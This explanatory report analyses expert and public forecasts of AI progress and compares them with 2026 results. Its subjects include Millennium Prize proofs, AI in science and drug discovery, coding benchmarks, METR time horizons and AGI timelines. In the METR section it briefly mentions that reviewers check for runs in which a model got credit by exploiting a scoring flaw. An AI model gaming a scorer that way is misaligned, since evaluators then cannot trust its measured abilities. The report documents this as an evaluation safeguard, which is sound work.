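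The Clay Mathematics Institute has so far worded its statements carefully. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), from September 11, describes the problem as "apparently" settled, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from December 4, still refers to "claims" about Navier–Stokes. The update calls the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance," but adds that reaching the required human understanding will be arduous. The more natural reading is that Clay was describing other people's announcements and withholding its own verdict, though FRI could argue that this already counts as a report of a solution.

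The 2030 question has a better chance of resolving "Yes" on either reading, though the prize could still come too late, since a delay as long as Perelman's would run well past 2030. The Riemann proof may take longer than the Navier–Stokes one because a journal's referees can't review 17 million lines of code as they would a paper. Clay may relax its conditions for a qualifying outlet if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, but this doesn't shorten the two-year wait.

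This makes the 10% forecast for 2027 hard to interpret. A panelist who saw a 40% chance of an AI proof by then, but only a 5% chance that Clay would confirm it in time, should have answered 2%. Many panelists with low forecasts did cite the two-year wait, so their forecasts may be a poor guide to what they expected from AI. On the Brier scale, 0 is the best score and 1 is the worst. If the question resolves "No," the median forecast will score 0.01 and Mayland's 0.0004, despite the proofs of 2026. If it resolves "Yes," they will score 0.81 and 0.96.

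The median expert probably didn't fully account for the wait. Forecasts of 10% and 20% imply a chance of about 4.5% a year until the end of 2027 and about 4% a year over the three years after that. Someone who applied the rule strictly would have forecast a chance near zero at first and a much higher one later. Mayland's forecasts follow that pattern, at roughly 1% and then 15% a year. The panel's 10% therefore seems to mix forecasts about mathematics with forecasts about Clay's procedures, in proportions nobody can determine.

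The forecast for 2040 is a better guide to what the experts believed about AI, because a two-year wait matters little over 15 years. The median expert gave a 60% chance of a solution by then, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. AI found a solution within a year, far sooner than most of the panel expected, though a single event can't show that 60% was a poor estimate.

### AI in scientific papers

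FRI also asked what percentage of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030. The term comes from a 2024 study by researchers at Harvard and the University of Chicago, who counted English-language papers whose abstracts contain at least one AI keyword. They started the keyword list with obvious terms such as "deep neural network," then went through three rounds of using software to find words that appear in similar contexts and having AI experts correct the list.

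| Field | 2022 | Median expert forecast for 2030 | IQR | Median public forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 3% | 25% | 15% to 50% | 20% |
| Materials science | 2% | 30% | 15% to 60% | 20% |
| Medicine | 3% | 30% | 20% to 50% | 24% |

The experts' median forecasts imply that these shares will grow by 30% to 40% a year, compared with 6% to 7% a year from 1985 to 2022. This comparison overstates the change somewhat, because most of the earlier growth came after 2015. The 2022 figures also predate almost all use of ChatGPT, and several panelists assumed the true share was already much higher when they answered.

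Panelists often gave low forecasts for reasons other than doubts about AI. Some expected scientists to use it so routinely that they would no longer mention it in abstracts, just as they don't mention using a computer. Others replied that publishers increasingly require authors to disclose AI use, although these disclosures usually appear in the body of a paper, where this method would miss them. Some thought theoretical physicists would be slow to mention AI, and that medical researchers would keep producing many observational studies for which AI is of little use.

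The measure can therefore miss a paper that relied on AI throughout and count one that only criticizes AI in its abstract. Surveys of scientists' AI use and estimates of how much of the literature AI has written measure different things, so they can't be used to update the 2022 baseline. If the original researchers don't repeat their study by the end of January 2031, FRI will replicate it or pay someone else to. The keyword list isn't public, so a replication could give a different result just because it used different keywords.

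### Drugs discovered with AI

FRI asked what share of US sales revenue from recently approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI, or from products derived from them. "Recently approved" covers the year in question and the year before, so the 2027 figure will include drugs approved since January 2026. The baseline was zero because regulators had not yet approved a drug known to qualify.

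| Year | Median expert forecast | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | Similar |
| 2030 | 5% | Similar |
| 2040 | 25% | Superforecasters 45%, public 15% |

US regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year, so each figure will cover roughly 100 drugs. A share of 1.6% could come from one or two drugs with average sales. A few drugs earn much of the industry's revenue, so a single AI-discovered blockbuster could push the share far above the forecast.

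The slow pace of clinical trials explains the low numbers for 2027 and 2030. A successful drug takes an average of 10.5 years to get from its first human trials to approval, so one that entered trials in 2023 would typically reach the market around 2034. Optimists hoped that AI would shorten the process and pointed to a review by Boston Consulting Group, which found 67 AI-discovered molecules in trials at the end of 2023. Between 80% and 90% of those that had finished the first phase had passed it, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. But only about 40% passed the second phase, no better than usual. If 58% pass the third, as drugs have in the past, about one in five would get through all three phases, compared with 9% to 15% historically. That higher success rate would be an improvement, but it wouldn't bring the first approvals forward.

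Drug discovery is one of the few areas where superforecasters expected more from AI than the experts did. Both groups were very unsure about 2040. The median expert's 25th and 75th percentile forecasts were 10% and 43%, and the median superforecaster's were 21% and 80%.

Much depends on which drugs FRI counts. It will count a drug if the company says it made significant use of AI methods available after 2022 to discover it, and will ask at least five outside experts about unclear cases. Some panelists expected AI to be a standard tool in every drug company by 2040. In that case, nearly all new drugs could qualify, even if AI had contributed little to most of them. On a strict reading of the 2022 cutoff, many of the molecules in the Boston Consulting Group review might not count. The number of AI-designed drugs in trials is therefore a poor proxy for the sales share. The first year FRI will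 measure, 2027, has yet to begin.

### Cognitive limitations in 2030

In Wave 1, FRI asked panelists to name the main weaknesses of AI systems and grouped their answers into seven types. In Wave 2, it asked panelists what percentage of LEAP's experts would agree, in a January 2031 vote, that each type was still a serious limitation of the best systems, meaning that it still constrained AI's economic value or real-world impact. As with the 2030 scenarios, the forecasts are expected vote shares, not probabilities.

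| Limitation | What it means | Median expert forecast | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Can't keep and use information across sessions | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Shallow reasoning | Weak causal and logical reasoning outside math and coding | 30% | 20% to 57% |
| Collaboration between systems | Can't divide up work or negotiate goals with other AI systems | 30% | 10% to 40% |
| Hallucination | Gives plausible but false information | 35% | 20% to 60% |
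| Generalization | Does badly on tasks unlike its training data | 50% | 25% to 60% |
| Embodiment | Struggles with the physical world and with input beyond text and images | 50% | 30% to 75% |
| Metacognition and continual learning | Can't reliably notice its own errors, ask for help or keep learning after training | 55% | 30% to 70% |

The public's medians were all between 25% and 35%, so it expected fewer complaints than the experts did about the last three.

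Panelists were most hopeful about memory because they saw engineering solutions, such as databases of earlier conversations that a model can search. But some doubted that a system could work on something continuously for years, as a human expert does. Many thought metacognition was the deepest problem. Models often fail to detect gaps in their own knowledge, and one forecaster saw no way to fix this with reinforcement learning. On embodiment, optimists pointed out that a self-driving Waymo car is already a kind of robot. A roboticist answered that training data for robots is severely scarce, and that companies can gather it only by putting many robots to work in the real world.

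The 2026 proofs bear on only part of this list. They weaken the case that training data limits a model's creativity, a limitation FRI included under generalization. They don't count against the forecast for shallow reasoning, because FRI's definition leaves out mathematics. Some panelists who expected reasoning to remain a serious weakness also predicted superhuman results in mathematics and code. They thought messier everyday problems would hold AI back.

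Newer test results on memory or hallucination can't settle these forecasts either, because the outcome depends on how the panel votes. The definition also sets no threshold for how much a weakness must matter. In 2031, one expert could call hallucination serious because it still causes occasional mistakes in hospitals, while another could see the same error rate and disagree because most businesses have learned to work around it.

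## Late 2025 to 2026: coding benchmarks, autonomous tasks and general AI

In Wave 3, FRI asked how far the best open-weight models would trail the best closed-weight ones. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Some developers publish them so that anyone can run or modify the model, while others keep them private and sell access. Panelists forecast the average of each group's top scores on four tests: FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3; the harder FrontierMath Tier 4; SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in software projects; and ARC-AGI-2, in which they infer the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. The top score on each test can come from a different model.

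In September 2025, the closed models averaged 30.0% and the open models 17.2%, according to Murphy and colleagues. Nearly all of the open models' average came from SWE-bench Verified, on which they scored 65.4%. They scored no more than 2.1% on any other benchmark.

| By the end of | Experts: closed | Experts: open | Public: closed | Public: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 35% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
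| 2027 | 50% | 37% | 40% | 31% |
| 2030 | 70% | 53% | 48% | 40% |

Panelists who expected a wide gap between open and closed models stressed the cost of computing power, and one estimated that open models had trailed by 6 to 22 months. Others thought that open developers would soon copy whatever the big labs invented. They pointed to Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, where the gap had shrunk from 8% to 1.7% in a year. Some expected both kinds of model to saturate the benchmarks by 2030, which would close the gap.

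The medians imply a longer lag than 6 to 22 months. Experts expected open models to score 37% at the end of 2027, about what they expected of closed models two years earlier. They expected open models to score 53% by 2030, close to the 50% they expected of closed models for 2027, so the lag grows to nearly three years.

Closed models have already passed the experts' forecast for 2030. Their best scores have reached at least 87% on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, 98% on Tier 4 and 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Even if their best ARC-AGI-2 score were still the 16% of September 2025, the four scores would average 70.5%. FRI's figure might differ somewhat, because FRI relies on official leaderboards and Epoch has since corrected many FrontierMath problems.

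### Hard programming problems

FRI included a coding benchmark in Wave 4 because models that can solve hard programming problems may be able to speed up AI research. The benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, takes its problems from programming contests and keeps adding new ones, so that models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. Its "Hard" category contains problems that almost no human contestants can solve.

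The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasters disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the experts' median forecast for 2030 about five years early. The forecast is for the best score on any of the benchmark's problem sets, so lower scores on later, harder sets can't reduce the result.

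But the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment on FRI's post. At the time of the survey, only four models had solved any. Each had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' 14% forecast for 2026 therefore amounts to solving two problems instead of one.

If the 15 problems are a random sample of hard contest problems, the standard error of the score is

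√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.333 × 0.667/15) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, using a method suited to small samples, runs from about 15% to 58%. A model that could solve only 14% of such problems in the long run would still get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. That sounds unlikely, but many companies test their models on the benchmark and the question counts only the best result. With ten such models and independent results, the chance that at least one would get five or more is nearly 40%. Real models tend to solve the same problems, so the true chance would be lower.

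Panelists were forecasting the highest published score, luck included, so the result shows that their median was too low. It is less certain how much better GPT-5.2 was than its predecessors, because it raised the number of problems that any model had solved by only two, from three to five.

FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It had found the same pattern in a September 2025 paper, in which both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI's progress on three older benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages. These three misses aren't independent, because the same few language models drove progress on all three benchmarks.

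### The 80% time horizon

Benchmark percentages are hard to relate to real work, and they stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. FRI used this measure in Wave 8.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score all of them. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then gives each model six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model got credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success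 to the time a person needs. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The exponent k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%, which works out at h × 4^(−1/k). If k is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

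The gap is usually larger than that. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 5.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 66 minutes for GPT-5.2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. It could sometimes finish much longer tasks than GPT-5.2 but was hardly more reliable on short ones.

In an 80% horizon of three hours, the three hours is how long the tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 80% is an average across tasks, so a model may always succeed at some three-hour tasks and always fail at others. The people METR times are new to the task, so someone who knows the project might need less than three hours.

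| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Median year for an 80% horizon of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and the experts' median was 10% higher.

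The experts' two medians imply that the horizon will grow more slowly after 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5) = 1.18 doublings, or one every 7.1 months over the roughly 8.4 months from the survey's opening to the end of 2026. At that pace, the horizon would pass 8 hours around September 2027. To reach 8 hours in 2030 instead, it would have to slow to one doubling every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' medians imply a smaller slowdown, to one doubling every 10 to 20 months, while the public's imply one doubling in more than seven years.

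Even the first part of the forecast was slower than the recent trend. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023. That estimate is for the 50% horizon, but METR describes the two trends as very similar. Doubling every 131 days, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach 5.8 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by March 2027.

Panelists had some reason to expect a slowdown. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier growth in 80%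 horizons may have come from this easier range. However, the rise from 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 186 for Mythos was in the harder range and took only about three months.

Measurement limits are another reason to forecast later dates. When METR added Mythos, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays where it was for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, a model with an 80% horizon of 8 hours would have a 50% horizon of roughly 40 to 80 hours. A panelist could have expected models to reach that level in 2027 but doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure it.

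### How firm the measurements are

METR's figures have wide margins of error. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon runs from 27 to 170 minutes, according to Metavert, and GPT-5.2's runs from 32 to 132 minutes. If the top of Mythos's interval were five times the bottom, as is typical of these models, the interval would run from about 1.4 to 7 hours. As with LiveCodeBench Pro, the question is about the best result from any model, in this case the longest horizon, which favors results that happen to be too high.

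The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. An adjustment of that size would raise Mythos from 3.1 hours to between 4.0 and 4.6, above every group's median for the end of 2026. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore firmer evidence than the number of hours, and forecasts of a slowdown are easier to test than the forecast of 3.4 hours.

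People close to the data also guessed low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, when the record was about five hours. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, since METR has few long tasks and the estimate's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

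According to Metavert, METR's page added no new measurements between May 8 and October 6, so its latest 80% figure was still Mythos's 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR published its next results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Mythos fell only slightly short of the experts' 3.4 hours, so newer models have very probably passed that figure.

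### General AI

FRI also asked about AGI in Wave 8. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. This is a high bar, since a system would not qualify if people still did better in even one of these occupations.

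The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this would happen, experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption.

The experts' dates for AGI leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 to account for this gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 (rather than 50%) and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5/0.8), halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This is a rough estimate, partly because panelists who doubted that AGI would arrive at all may also have given later dates than the rest.

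The panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030, but didn't expect AGI until two decades or more later. Part of the reason is that the AGI date depends on a vote, which may lag behind the technology. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate all jobs. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

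Evidence from late 2026 supports this distinction. METR had models design new AI evaluations as part of its November tests, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch is one small research organization, so the result doesn't show how models would do in other workplaces, but FRI's definition requires models to succeed in every workplace.

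The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that time horizons exaggerate what AI can do. He compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that others had extrapolated from models' scores on an index of many benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference could come from errors in the extrapolation, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Still, with a gap this large, an eight-hour result on METR's tasks could arrive years before AI can reliably do a day of ordinary research work.

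The AGI question leaves out physical work. In a Wave 1 question, the median expert expected driverless taxis to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from an estimated 0.27% in late 2024, according to Murphy and colleagues. Superforecasters expected 8% and the public 12%. Optimists cited the safety record of Waymo, the largest US operator, and its growth of about 8.5 times in a year. Skeptics said the technology had to be adjusted for each city and had mostly not operated in snow and ice. Regulation and price also affect the number of trips, so the forecasts depend only partly on what the cars can do.

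In Wave 8, FRI also asked when the rapid-progress scenario would arrive, but it left the answers out of its summary. It did compare answers to the one question it repeated from Wave 1, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by importance. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individually, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level.
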